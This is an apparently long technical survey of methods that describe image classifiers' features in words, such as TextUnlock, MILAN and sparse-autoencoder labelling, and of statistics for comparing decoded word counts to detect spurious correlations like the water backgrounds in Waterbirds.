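The duck from earlier had probabilities of 82% for "waterbird" and 18% for "landbird". If the mapped features give 60% and 40%, the loss is 0.58. It falls to its minimum of 0.47 when they give 82% and 18%, and rises again if they give "waterbird" more than 82%.

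Sammani and colleagues applied this to 40 classifiers, using ImageNet's training pictures without their labels. Accuracy fell by about 0.2 percentage points on average, and from 76.13% to 75.80% for a ResNet-50. The network does get its answers from the picture's features, because accuracy fell to about 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes, when they replaced those features with random numbers or with the average features of all pictures.

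The method also worked for classifiers trained on other datasets:

| Dataset | Classes | Classifier | Original accuracy | After mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places365 (scenes) | 365 | DenseNet161 | 56.13% | 55.54% |
| DTD (textures) | 47 | ResNet-50 | 69.47% | 69.26% |
| EuroSAT (satellite pictures) | 10 | ResNet-50 | 93.95% | 94.23% |

These results show that the mapped features preserve the classifier's answers. They don't test any word that isn't a class name.

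### From mapped features to sentences

To get sentences from f̃, Sammani and colleagues adapted ZeroCap. A frozen GPT-2 starts from the words "an image of a", preceded by a few adjustable prefix vectors. At each step, the program adds each of GPT-2's candidates for the next word to the sentence so far and uses the text encoder to measure how well each result matches f̃. Softmax turns these similarities into target probabilities. The program then adjusts the prefix vectors to bring GPT-2's probabilities closer to the targets, and adds the word that is now most probable. It writes 20 sentences this way and keeps the one that best matches f̃.

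GPT-2 proposes the words, so the language prior still has some influence. But the program checks each proposal against the mapped features, whereas a decoder like DeViL's continues from a prefix without this check.

Sammani and colleagues compared the sentences with human captions from COCO. ZeroCap and ConZIC, the two earlier methods in the table, also do no training of their own on captioned pictures, but both rely on CLIP. SPICE compares the objects, attributes and relations that the texts mention, while BLEU-4 depends more on matching sequences of words.

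| Method | Image model | CIDEr | SPICE | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroCap | CLIP | 14.6 | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| ConZIC | CLIP | 12.8 | 5.2 | 1.3 |
| TextUnlock | ResNet-50 | 15.9 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| TextUnlock | ConvNeXtV2 | 17.9 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| TextUnlock with GPT-4o mini | ConvNeXtV2 | 18.7 | 7.2 | 4.4 |

TextUnlock leads on CIDEr and SPICE even though its ResNet-50 was trained on 1.2 million ImageNet pictures, a tiny fraction of CLIP's training data. Sammani and colleagues attribute its lower BLEU-4 scores to style. In support, they showed GPT-4o mini six COCO captions and had it write sentences from the detected words, which raised BLEU-4 to 4.4. This step makes the text read more like a COCO caption, but it requires another language model and some captions.

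All these CIDEr scores are well below LiMBeR's score for an encoder trained on class labels, but well above its scores for random encoders. The comparison is rough because LiMBeR used a variant of CIDEr. Still, it suggests that TextUnlock conveys some of what people mention in captions, though much less than a translator trained on captions.

### Do the class names fix the meaning of other words?

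TextUnlock's usefulness for finding spurious correlations depends on words like "water", which usually aren't class names. Sammani and colleagues argue that features mapped close to a class name will also be close to words associated with it. For example, features mapped close to "goldfish" would also be close to "fins" and "orange" if those words are near "goldfish" in the text encoder's space.

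With only a few classes, matching the output leaves the similarities with other words largely undetermined. For example, a text encoder with three numbers per vector might encode "mallard" as (1, 0, 0), "red fox" as (0, 1, 0) and "water" as (0.6, 0, 0.8). The small network could map a duck picture to (0.8, 0, 0.6) or to (0.8, 0, −0.6). Both have a similarity of 0.8 with "mallard" and 0 with "red fox", so the loss is the same, but the similarity with "water" is 0.96 for the first and 0 for the second.

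EuroSAT's ten class names can constrain at most ten of MiniLM's 384 dimensions, so TextUnlock's high accuracy on EuroSAT is almost no evidence that its mapping works for other words. Sammani and colleagues say that learning a meaningful mapping isn't feasible for Waterbirds, which has two classes, so TextUnlock is of no use for the standard test case of a spurious correlation.

A thousand class names could constrain all 384 dimensions, but the loss depends on the picture only through the classifier's output probabilities. If a mallard on a lake and a mallard on grass get the same 1,000 probabilities, the ideal f̃ is the same for both, and so is the score for "water". That score then depends on how the text encoder relates "water" to the classes to which the classifier assigns high probability. A real network only approximates this ideal, so its output may retain some other information from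 the features, but the training does not encourage this.

Because TextUnlock depends on the classifier's output, its text is closer than TExplain's to what the classifier decides. If someone retrained the classifier's last layer to ignore the background and then trained a new TextUnlock network, the text could change, unlike TExplain's sentences. But TextUnlock is less suitable for finding out what else the features encode.

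Sammani and colleagues report some errors that come from the text encoder's associations. They scored pictures against the 20,000 most common English words. For the class "drake", a male duck, the top words included "Rihanna" and "lyric", because the text encoder associated "drake" more strongly with the musician than with the bird. The words for the African grey parrot included "Tanzania" and "purple". Sammani and colleagues say that useful words such as "duck" also appeared, and that the wrong ones contributed only about 0.01% of the prediction score.

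Such errors are easy to recognise, unlike associations that happen to be plausible. Sammani and colleagues found "lobster hammer" among the top concepts for hammerhead sharks and interpreted it as referring to the head's shape. It may equally come from the word "hammer" in the class name. For a dumbbell, the top concept was an arm lifting something, which they linked to a known bias in ImageNet, where most pictures of dumbbells also show an arm. But texts about dumbbells also mention lifting, so the example can't show that the classifier learned the association from the pictures.

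The same question arises when TextUnlock ranks words by their importance to a class. Sammani and colleagues use it to build a concept bottleneck model, which scores named concepts first and then computes the classes from those scores. If c is the text encoder's vector for "water" and u its vector for "waterbird", the contribution of water to that class is

(f̃ · c)(c · u)

If the two factors are 0.5 and 0.6, the contribution is 0.30. The 0.6 is the similarity of the two texts, so it would be the same whether a classifier ignores water or depends on it. These models are accurate (a ResNet-50 reaches 73.9% on ImageNet), but accuracy alone doesn't show that the original classifier gives each word the same importance as they do.

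Two further tests are inconclusive. Replacing MiniLM with any of three other text encoders changed ResNet-50's accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, but encoders that reproduce the classes equally well could still disagree about other words. Sammani and colleagues also compared the top concepts with those that CLIP finds in the same pictures, and found agreement of 0.68–0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. This suggests that the words often fit the picture, but if a classifier discarded the background, a faithful description of its features should disagree with CLIP's.

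### Describing a single neuron

The methods so far describe features that combine hundreds or thousands of numbers. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which describes one neuron (one of the numbers that a layer computes) at a time. MILAN represents each neuron by the 15 pictures that activate it most, each with a mask marking the regions where the neuron is active.

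MILAN then looks for a description d that fits this set of regions E. The obvious choice is the description with the highest probability given the regions, p(d | E), but this favours phrases that people use for everything. MILAN therefore uses pointwise mutual information, which also takes into account how common the description is in general:

pmi(d; E) = log p(d | E) − log p(d)

A description scores well if the regions make it much more probable than usual. Subtracting log p(d) directly corrects for the language prior, and none of the translators trained on captions includes this correction.

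Subtracting all of log p(d) penalises common words like "the" and "of" so heavily that the highest-scoring descriptions tend to be ungrammatical. MILAN multiplies log p(d) by 0.2 to reduce the effect, and considers only 50 candidates with a high p(d | E).

Suppose that a neuron responds to splashing water and that the candidates have these probabilities (using natural logarithms):

| Description | p(d \| E) | p(d) | log p(d \| E) | Full subtraction | MILAN's weighting |
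|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 0.2 | 0.05 | −1.61 | 1.39 | −1.01 |
| splashes of water | 0.1 | 0.0005 | −2.30 | 5.30 | **−0.78** |
| splash water | 0.001 | 0.000001 | −6.91 | 6.91 | −4.14 |

Without the subtraction, "water" scores highest because it is the most probable description. With the full subtraction, the clumsy "splash water" scores highest because people almost never write it. MILAN's weighting selects "splashes of water", which is more specific than "water" and still reasonably probable.

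MILAN gets both probabilities from models trained on descriptions written by people, so it doesn't use ordinary captions but still depends on human annotation. The descriptions cover 20,000 neurons from seven image models. For each neuron, three people looked at a set of image regions and described what the regions had in common.

They tested MILAN on networks it had not been trained on, using BERTScore to compare its descriptions with people's. The subtraction raised the score for all four networks by 0.01 to 0.08. For a ResNet trained on ImageNet, the score rose from 0.27 to 0.35, while NetDissect, an earlier method that chooses from a fixed list of concepts, scored 0.25. The gains suggest that the subtraction works, though agreement with people remained modest.

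MILAN's errors included calling brass instruments noodle dishes and giving vague answers such as "similar color patterns". It sometimes described the surroundings instead of the marked region, which is a serious fault when the question is whether a neuron responds to a duck or to the water around it. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* uses agreement with people to check the trained models, and uses other experiments, such as deleting neurons, to look for evidence of usefulness.

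A correct description of the top 15 pictures may also miss some of what the neuron responds to. A neuron that responds most to splashing water might respond more weakly to snow or glass, and pictures of those would not be among the top 15.

### Labelling the features of sparse autoencoders

Single neurons are often hard to describe because they respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so concepts share neurons. Researchers now try to separate the concepts with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites a feature vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. These directions are called SAE features.

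Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, trained SAEs with 8,192 such directions on the image encoders of two vision-language models. For a vector z, their SAE computes

a = TopK(zW + b)

TopK keeps the largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. A second set of weights reconstructs z from the few numbers that remain. Training uses only pictures, so the thousands of SAE features it produces have no names.

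The usual way to name SAE features resembles MILAN's method, but uses a general vision-language model instead of one trained on descriptions of neurons. An SAE feature has an activation at each position in a picture, and the average over positions is the picture's score. The program selects the pictures with the highest scores, five in this study, and asks the vision-language model what they have in common. The program can either hide the regions where the feature is inactive or overlay a heat map of the activation.

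To check the labels, Ferrando and colleagues generated new pictures from them and measured how often these activated the SAE feature more than random ImageNet pictures did. For the encoder of Gemma 3, the generated pictures did so 72% of the time when the labels came from pictures with hidden regions and 79% of the time when the labels came from heat maps, compared with 50% expected by chance.

The labels can also name the wrong part of the picture. If the pictures that most activate an SAE feature for branches all contain a bird, the label may be "bird perched on a branch". Ferrando and colleagues call this contextual bias. They looked at the 300 SAE features for which these labels differed most in quality from the labels from steering, a method that adds the SAE feature to the encoder's processing of a blank picture. Over 40% of the labels made with heat maps named an animal where steering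 indicated a background, compared with under 8% of those made with hidden regions.

These 300 cases were selected for disagreement, so the problem is probably less common among SAE features in general. Still, this kind of error can hide a spurious correlation. An SAE feature that responds to water could get the label "duck" because ducks appear in its top pictures, and a researcher would then conclude that the model had learned to recognize ducks. Hiding the inactive regions reduces this risk, but for Gemma 3 it also gave labels that did worse in the test with generated pictures.

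Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, warn that labels written after the features are learned may be too simple or too broad. They also cite recent work that questions whether each SAE feature corresponds to a single concept and whether SAE features remain stable under distribution shift. If they don't, a label based on training pictures may not fit what the feature responds to in new ones. Peirone and colleagues instead reconstruct image vectors from a fixed list of words. Every component then has a name from the outset, but the method needs a model like CLIP that already connects pictures with text.

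### The methods side by side

Each method brings in knowledge from outside the image model at some point, and a word in its text may come from there:

| Method | Trained part | Training data | What the text describes | Outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TExplain, DeViL, LiMBeR | Translator | Pictures with captions | Features of a picture; in DeViL also of a layer or location | Captions and the language decoder |
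| LatentLens | Translator | Pictures with captions | Single translated image vectors | Captions, and a language model's vectors for words in picture descriptions |
| Text-to-Concept | Linear map | ImageNet pictures and CLIP's vectors for them | Features of a picture, or the weights for a class | CLIP, and either the researcher's phrases or GPT-2 |
| TEXTER | Linear map, and an SAE where needed | ImageNet pictures and CLIP's vectors for them | Features that contributed most to a prediction | CLIP, and the two models that write the candidate descriptions |
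| TextUnlock | Small network; prefix vectors during decoding | Pictures and the classifier's output probabilities | Features of a picture, as far as they affect the output | Class names, the text encoder, and either a word list or GPT-2 |
| MILAN | Description model and language model | People's descriptions of image regions | A single neuron | The annotators' descriptions and the choice of pictures |
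| Labels from top pictures | SAE | Pictures only | A single SAE feature | The vision-language model that writes the label, and the choice of pictures |

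## Counting decoded words in training and held-out images

A sentence decoded from one picture may contain an odd word because of random sampling, so researchers decode many pictures and count the words. Words that are frequent in both the training set and a held-out set are candidates for shared concepts, and words whose frequency differs between the two sets may indicate a distribution shift. Taghanaki and colleagues used TExplain in this way to look for spurious correlations in two datasets. However, a change in the counts can come from the pictures, the language decoder or the model under study, and the counts alone aren't enough to identify the cause.

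### From sentences to counts

The program first decodes every picture in both sets with the same translator and sampling settings. It then merges the forms of each word, such as "duck" and "ducks", and counts how often each word occurs in each set.

The statistics for comparing such counts come from research on written and spoken text. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) compared the words that Democrats and Republicans used in the US Senate. It merged word forms with a stemmer, a set of rules that reduces words like "speed" and "speeding" to a common root. A stemmer doesn't merge "duck" with "mallard", so if the training text mostly has "duck" and the held-out text mostly has "mallard", the comparison will show a difference even though the concept is much the same. A dictionary that groups words under broader ones can merge the two, but then the counts no longer distinguish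 the species.

Many programs also drop very common words such as "the" and "of". Monroe and colleagues advise against this because the dropped words usually include some that matter, such as "her" in speeches about abortion. In text about pictures, dropping common words would remove "on", "in" and "under", and with them most descriptions of where things are.

Finally, the program divides each count by the total number of words, because a larger set of images produces higher counts. These shares sum to 1, which causes a small distortion. If "water" becomes rarer, the share of every other word rises, even if the decoder writes those words just as often per picture. Measuring the percentage of sentences that contain each word avoids this.

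### Measuring the difference

Suppose that a researcher decodes 100 training pictures and 100 held-out pictures of waterbirds, with ten sentences for each picture, and keeps seven words. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Word | Training count | Held-out count | Log-odds ratio | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 900 | 500 | 0.86 | 12.9 |
| bird | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| swimming | 300 | 160 | 0.68 | 6.7 |
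| flying | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| tree | 60 | 400 | −1.84 | −14.6 |
| grass | 36 | 240 | −1.65 | −10.9 |
| kayak | 4 | 0 | 1.61 | 1.5 |
| Total | 2,000 | 2,000 | | |

The simplest measure is the overlap of the top k words, which is the number of words among the k most frequent in both sets, divided by k. The three most frequent words are "water", "bird" and "swimming" in training and "water", "bird" and "tree" in the held-out set, so the overlap is 2/3. It falls to 2/4 for the top four words and rises to 4/5 for the top five. Because the result depends on k, a researcher should choose k before seeing the counts or report the overlap for several values of k. The overlap also ignores how frequent the words are, so "water" counts as shared although its frequency fell from 45% in training to 25% in the held-out set.

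Jensen-Shannon divergence uses all the shares at once. If P(w) and Q(w) are the shares of word w in the two sets, and M(w) is their average, the divergence is

JSD = ½ Σ P(w) log₂(P(w)/M(w)) + ½ Σ Q(w) log₂(Q(w)/M(w))

The divergence is 0 when all the shares are the same and 1 when the sets have no words in common. In the example it is 0.11, of which "tree" contributes 0.05 and "water" 0.02. Researchers can use it to find which of several held-out sets is closest to the training set, but a single number doesn't show which words changed or in which direction.

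For individual words, Monroe and colleagues recommend the log-odds ratio with a Dirichlet prior. The odds of a word are its count divided by the count of all other words. The prior adds a small number of imaginary occurrences to each count, which keeps rare words from producing extreme results. With y₁ and y₂ for the word's counts in the two sets, n₁ and n₂ for the total counts, α for the imaginary occurrences of this word and α₀ for those of all words together, the log-odds ratio is

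δ = log[(y₁ + α) / (n₁ + α₀ − y₁ − α)] − log[(y₂ + α) / (n₂ + α₀ − y₂ − α)]

Its variance is approximately the sum of the reciprocals of the four numbers in the brackets:

σ² ≈ 1/(y₁ + α) + 1/(n₁ + α₀ − y₁ − α) + 1/(y₂ + α) + 1/(n₂ + α₀ − y₂ − α)

Dividing δ by σ gives a z-score, which measures how large the difference is compared with what chance would produce. Values beyond about ±2 are conventionally significant.

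In the example, the prior adds 100 imaginary words, including 20 for "water" and one for "kayak". For "water", the log-odds ratio is log(920/1,180) − log(520/1,580) = 0.86, and σ is 0.067, so z is 12.9. "Kayak" has a higher log-odds ratio of 1.61, but its z-score is 1.5 because the word occurs only four times. Without the prior, its log-odds ratio would be infinite.

Monroe and colleagues use speeches about abortion to show why simpler rankings mislead. When they ranked words by the difference in their shares, "to" ranked first for the Democrats and "the" for the Republicans, because the shares of the most common words vary most by chance. Ranking by odds alone favoured rare words. The odds of using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times as high for Republicans as for Democrats, but those of using "April" were 7.4 times as high. Ranking by z-score moved words about babies and women towards the top.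 Some common words remained there, so Monroe and colleagues also made α proportional to each word's usual frequency. For decoded text, the usual frequencies could come from a broad mix of pictures. This adjustment serves much the same purpose as MILAN's correction for common phrases.

### Counting pictures instead of sentences

The formula for σ treats every word as an independent draw, but decoded words are far from independent because all the sentences from a picture come from the same feature vector. If a translator wrongly maps one duck's features close to "kayak", that single mistake may put the word in hundreds of the picture's sentences.

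A standard formula from survey statistics gives the size of the problem. If each picture yields m sentences, and ρ is the correlation between two sentences from the same picture in whether they contain a given word, the sentences carry as much information as

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. TExplain samples 1,000 sentences per picture. With a correlation of 0.5, these are worth about two independent sentences, and with a correlation of 0.1, about ten. Sampling a million sentences would hardly help, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ.

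In the invented example, if the ten sentences from each picture always agreed, the z-score for "water" would fall from 12.9 to about 4, and that for "swimming" from 6.7 to about 2. If the researcher instead sampled 1,000 sentences from each of the same pictures and kept using the formula, the score for "water" would rise to about 130.

To avoid this, a researcher can resample by image, a form of the bootstrap. The program draws 100 pictures at random, with replacement, from the 100 in a set, so some appear several times and others not at all. It takes all the sentences from each drawn picture, does the same for the other set, and recalculates the log-odds ratio. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the ratios give a confidence interval that reflects the number of pictures.

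The difference matters most for small groups. The Waterbirds training set has only 56 pictures of waterbirds on land, so TExplain would generate 56,000 sentences for this group. If half of these sentences mentioned water, treating them as independent would give a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. If either all or none of the sentences from each picture mentioned water, the true standard error would be 6.7 points.

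Resampling by image keeps the translator fixed, so it doesn't measure how much the count varies between translators. A translator retrained from a different random start might produce somewhat different words for the same features, so a careful study would repeat the count with several translators.

### TExplain's word clouds

Taghanaki and colleagues compared word clouds for the training and test images of Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues had used oceans and natural lakes for the water backgrounds and bamboo and broadleaf forests for the land backgrounds. In training, 95% of the birds in each class have the matching background. In the test set, half of each class is on land and half on water, so that there are enough unusual combinations to measure accuracy on them.

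In the word cloud for training pictures of waterbirds, "water" was much more prominent than "bird". For test pictures of waterbirds, the two words were closer in prominence, and "grass", "tree" and "branch" appeared, which had not been prominent in training. For landbirds, "water" and "beach" appeared only in the test set, where "water" was a dominant word. Taghanaki and colleagues conclude that TExplain identified significant shifts in the features between training and test. They give no counts or confidence intervals for the word clouds. They also write that the model had not encountered waterbirds on land during training, but the standard training set contains 56 such images.

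Taghanaki and colleagues made similar word clouds for ImageNet-9, which sorts ImageNet pictures into nine broad categories. In the cloud for fish, "water" was larger than "fish". "Street", "truck" and "car" stood out for wheeled vehicles, and "tree" and "branch" for birds. They take these results as a strong indication that the classifier relies on shortcuts. They also hid the bird in one picture and the car in another behind pieces of the background, and the classifier still predicted kinds of bird for the first and kinds of wheeled vehicle for the second.

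They interpret other words from the same word clouds as evidence about the pictures. "Man" was prominent for fish, and they suggest that the dataset contains many pictures of fishermen with their catch. For dogs, they link "grass" and "Frisbee" to outdoor pictures and "beds" to indoor ones. They treat "water" as evidence about the classifier, although the same procedure produced all these words and nothing in the counts justifies treating it differently.

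There is good evidence that classifiers use backgrounds in ImageNet-9, but it comes from changing the pictures. The dataset belongs to the Background Challenge, whose test pictures have altered backgrounds. Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022), in *MaskTune*, give the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 on several versions:

| Test pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 96.3% |
| Object on the background of another picture from its own category | 89.8% |
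| Object without a background | 85.6% |
| Object on a random background | 75.6% |

The most useful comparison is between the two versions in which the object has been cut out and pasted onto a new background. Accuracy is 14.2 points lower when that background is random. Since both versions involve pasting, the wrong kind of background must cause many errors. These figures are averages over all nine categories, so they don't show whether the classifier relies on water to recognise fish.

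### What naming the picture's contents would produce

Before treating TExplain's clouds for Waterbirds as evidence about a classifier, we should ask what they would look like if the decoder simply named what was in each picture. Such a null model needs only the number of pictures in each group, which *ExMap* (2024) lists for the standard dataset:

| Bird and background | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
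| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| Share of landbirds on water | 5.0% | 50% |
| Share of waterbirds on water | 95.0% | 50% |

Suppose the decoder writes "bird" at an average rate b for every picture. It writes "water" at a rate w when the background is water, and never when it is land. If s is the share of pictures with a water background, the ratio of "water" to "bird" over a whole set is

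s × w / b

Taghanaki and colleagues found the two words roughly balanced for the test waterbirds, where s is 0.5. This means that w is about twice b. With this one number fixed, and with the same rates assumed for landbirds, the null model predicts the other three word clouds:

| Pictures | Predicted ratio of "water" to "bird" | TExplain's word cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, test | 1.0 (used to set w) | Roughly balanced |
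| Waterbirds, training | 1.9 | "Water" much stronger |
| Landbirds, training | 0.1 | "Water" not identified |
| Landbirds, test | 1.0 | "Water" dominant |

The predictions agree with all three. The null model also accounts for the land words. The share of waterbirds on land rises from 5% in the training set to 50% in the test set, so words for forest scenery should become ten times as frequent. "Beach" fits too, since some water backgrounds are oceans.

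This calculation does not use the classifier. If the features carry enough information about the background for the translator to name it, the clouds will look the same whether the classifier relies on water, ignores it or was never trained on Waterbirds. The clouds are therefore some evidence that the features encode the background, but not that the classifier depends on it.

The same explanation may apply to another number in TExplain, the share of training pictures whose most frequent decoded word was not "bird". Taghanaki and colleagues looked for these pictures so they could mask parts of them and train on them again. They give the share as 29% in the text and 26% in the results table. Water backgrounds appear in 1,241 of the 4,795 training pictures, or 25.9%. A decoder that named backgrounds would give about this share if "water" usually appeared more often than "bird" in the words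 decoded from pictures with water backgrounds, and tree words rarely did for pictures with forest backgrounds. The paper doesn't list the selected pictures, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

The group counts describe the pictures imperfectly. When some of the same researchers inspected Waterbirds for *MaskTune*, they found that some backgrounds already contained birds, so a picture labelled "landbird" could also show a waterbird. They also found landbirds mislabelled as waterbirds because of similar species names. After they corrected both faults, a ResNet-50 reached 80.8% accuracy in its worst group, compared with the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues had reported. Some of that gain may come from differences in training, but the faults clearly matter. The TExplain paper doesn't state which version of the dataset it used. A better null model would start from descriptions of the pictures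 rather than from the group counts.

### Comparing pictures through their captions

An ordinary captioning model can provide these descriptions. It uses the same images but not the features of the classifier under study, so counting the words in its captions gives an image-only baseline. Two existing methods compare sets of images through captions, although neither was designed as a control for decoded text.

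*Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces VisDiff, a method for describing how two sets of pictures differ. VisDiff picks 20 pictures at random from each set and captions them with BLIP-2, a vision-language model. From these captions, the language model GPT-4 proposes differences, such as "people posing for a picture". VisDiff repeats this with other random samples to collect more proposals. It then uses CLIP to score how well each proposal fits every picture in both sets, and ranks the proposals by how well their scores separate the sets. A statistical test removes proposals whose scores don't differ significantly between the sets. Each picture contributes one score to this test, so the sample size is the number of pictures rather than the number of sentences.

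To test VisDiff, Dunlap and colleagues assembled 187 pairs of image sets with known differences. Of these, 37 pair ordinary ImageNet pictures with versions in another style or setting, such as sketches or scenes at dusk. For the other 150, GPT-4 wrote pairs of descriptions at three levels of difficulty, and a search engine supplied 100 pictures for each description. An easy pair might be "dogs playing in a park" and "cats playing in a park", while a hard pair might be "people doing yoga in the mountains" and "people meditating in the mountains".

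GPT-4 scored each answer 1 for a full match with the known difference, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for no match. On a sample of 200 answers, its scores correlated at 0.80 with the average of four human judges. The table gives average scores for the top-ranked answer, with the score for the best of the top five in brackets. CLIP ranked the proposals from all three sources.

| Pairs of image sets | BLIP-2 captions, read by GPT-4 | Pictures in a grid, read by GPT-4V | Difference in average features, decoded by BLIP-2 |
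|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet styles and settings | 0.78 (0.96) | 0.86 (0.92) | 0.68 (0.85) |
| Easy | 0.88 (0.99) | 0.95 (1.00) | 0.48 (0.69) |
| Medium | 0.75 (0.86) | 0.75 (0.87) | 0.13 (0.33) |
| Hard | 0.61 (0.80) | 0.57 (0.74) | 0.12 (0.23) |

The method in the last column decodes features directly, so it is close to the subject here. BLIP-2 averages the features of each sample, subtracts one average from the other and turns the result into text. This did worse than captions at every difficulty level, and very badly on the medium and hard pairs. Dunlap and colleagues think that subtraction works when one set has something the other lacks, as with clip art and photographs, but that "cat" minus "dog" has no clear meaning. Decoding each picture separately and then counting words avoids this problem. The comparison also favoured captions because GPT-4 helped to write the caption-based proposals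 but not those decoded from features.

Still, these results give little reason to decode features just to find out how two sets of pictures differ, because captions do this well and don't require training a translator for each classifier. Decoded text is worth producing only if it shows something about the classifier that captions can't.

Captions can even help to describe a classifier's errors. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, introduced a method called Bias-to-Text. It takes the pictures of one class that a classifier got wrong, captions them with ClipCap and extracts common keywords. It then checks each keyword a with a score based on CLIP:

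score(a) = sim(a, wrong) − sim(a, correct)

Here sim is the average cosine similarity between the keyword and a set of pictures, so a keyword scores high when it fits the misclassified pictures better than the correctly classified ones. For the waterbird class, "bamboo" scored 2.85, while "species" and "bird" scored close to zero because they fit both sets equally well.

Across the two classes of Waterbirds, the method found "forest", "bamboo" and "ocean". On other datasets, it found "illustration" for artistic versions of ImageNet pictures and "flower" for ants that a classifier mistook for bees. It also found "cave" for wardrobes in photographs of household objects from around the world, because wardrobes in low-income countries often stand in dark rooms.

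All the words in Bias-to-Text come from the pictures. The classifier's correct and incorrect answers only determine which pictures to caption. This still connects the words to the classifier's behaviour, which is an advantage over TExplain's comparison of training and test pictures. For example, "forest" is associated with a classifier's errors if it is common in the waterbird pictures the classifier gets wrong and rare in those it gets right.

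A keyword with a high score may not name the cause of the errors, however. Forest pictures may also be darker or more cluttered, and the classifier might fail for that reason. Kim and colleagues support their score by showing that keywords with higher scores mark groups of pictures with lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.95 across keywords). But their measure of a group's accuracy also depends on how well CLIP similarity to the keyword separates correct from incorrect predictions. The two numbers therefore measure almost the same thing, and a strong correlation was nearly guaranteed.

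### Why some things are counted more than others

Captions and decoded text both mention some things much more readily than others. The number of times a word occurs depends on how many pictures show the thing and on how often the text names it when it is there:

count ≈ number of pictures × share showing it × rate of naming it

The ratio of a word's counts in two sets does not depend on how often the decoded text names something that a picture shows, provided that this rate is the same in both sets. If 95% of training pictures and 50% of test pictures show water, the counts will differ by a factor of 1.9 whether the text names water for all of those pictures or for one in ten. The comparison of "water" between the training and test sets of Waterbirds is therefore fairly robust.

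Comparing the counts of "water" and "fish" in ImageNet-9 can be misleading, because captions may use the two words at very different rates. A caption for a picture of a fish may call it a tench, trout, goldfish or shark, which divides the count among several words, while the water is nearly always called "water". "Water" could then outnumber "fish" even if every caption named both the animal and its surroundings. Counting every species as "fish" would be a simple way to check for this.

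How often the text names a feature also affects whether a word count can detect a change in it. Suppose that two sets each have 1,000 pictures, with one sentence per picture, and that a colour and a texture each appear in 20% of the pictures in the first set and 40% in the second. If the sentences mention the colour for half of the pictures that have it, the counts will be about 100 in the first set and 200 in the second. If they mention the texture for 1% of the pictures that have it, the counts will be about two and four. The log ratio is 0.69 in both cases. Using the reciprocals of the counts for the variance, the z-score is 5.7 for the colour and 0.8 for the texture. The researcher would report the change in colour and miss the equal change in texture.

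Large differences in word frequency are realistic, since Kamath and colleagues found that LAION's captions contain the word "black" far more often than descriptions of position. The language decoder also has its own bias toward certain words, and *Decoder-as-a-Probe* measured such word priors.

*On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways captions depart from pictures. A caption has selection bias if it leaves out something the picture shows, such as an object's size, and perturbation bias if it gets something wrong. The paper's example is a large black cat with the caption "A cat that is red color", which omits the size and changes the colour.

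They then analysed what models like CLIP learn from such captions. Under the assumptions of their mathematical model, the learned features depend only on the attributes that captions neither omit nor change. The proof uses a simplified version of the loss that real models minimise, so the result may not hold exactly for CLIP. To the extent that it does, CLIP's features would contain no information about texture if captions never mentioned it. A method that scores concepts with CLIP could then not detect a change in texture, however many pictures it used. VisDiff and Bias-to-Text both rely on CLIP for their final check, so they would have this limitation too.

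Cai and colleagues point out that such omissions can also be useful. A model that learns to ignore an attribute will not be misled when that attribute changes, so it may be more robust to a distribution shift. But such omissions only hinder someone trying to find out what a different classifier has learned.

How often a thing is named when it's present may also differ between the two sets, and then the rate doesn't cancel. People tend to leave out what seems obvious, so they may mention the trees around a duck more often than the water around it. The count of "tree" would then increase by more than the number of forest pictures does. A captioning model trained on the same captions as the translator should name and omit similar things, so its captions are a better baseline than those of a model trained on other data.

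### Departures from the baseline

To say anything about a classifier, decoded text has to differ from what the pictures alone would produce. With an image-only baseline, a researcher can compare how much a word changes in the two kinds of text:

D = log(decoded rate in training / decoded rate in test) − log(caption rate in training / caption rate in test)

Suppose that captions mention water for 95% of the training waterbirds and 50% of the test waterbirds. If the decoded text shows the same fall, D is zero and the change in the pictures accounts for the whole change in the decoded text. If the decoded text falls only from 95% to 80%, D is −0.47, and the decoded text mentions water for many birds on land whose captions don't mention it. The features might encode waterbirds and water in nearly the same way, which would be an interesting discovery about the classifier. Or the translator might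 be inferring the water from the bird, which it can learn to do from its training captions.

Comparing two classifiers on the same pictures helps to separate these explanations. One could be trained on Waterbirds with the usual 95% match between bird and background, and the other trained with no link between bird and background, like the networks of Kirichenko and colleagues. Each classifier needs its own translator, trained on the same captions. Because the pictures, captions and language decoder are the same for both, a consistent difference in how often the text mentions water would have to come from the features or from chance differences between the translators. Training several translators for each classifier would show how large the chance differences are.

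When the groups are known, as in Waterbirds, a researcher can also remove the effect of the backgrounds by weighting the test pictures. Sagawa and colleagues do this for accuracy by averaging the groups' accuracies in proportion to their sizes in training. The same weights would work for word counts. A test waterbird on water would count 1.9 times and one on land 0.1 times, which restores the 95% share of water backgrounds. Under the null model, the weighted test counts would match the training counts, so any remaining difference would need another explanation.

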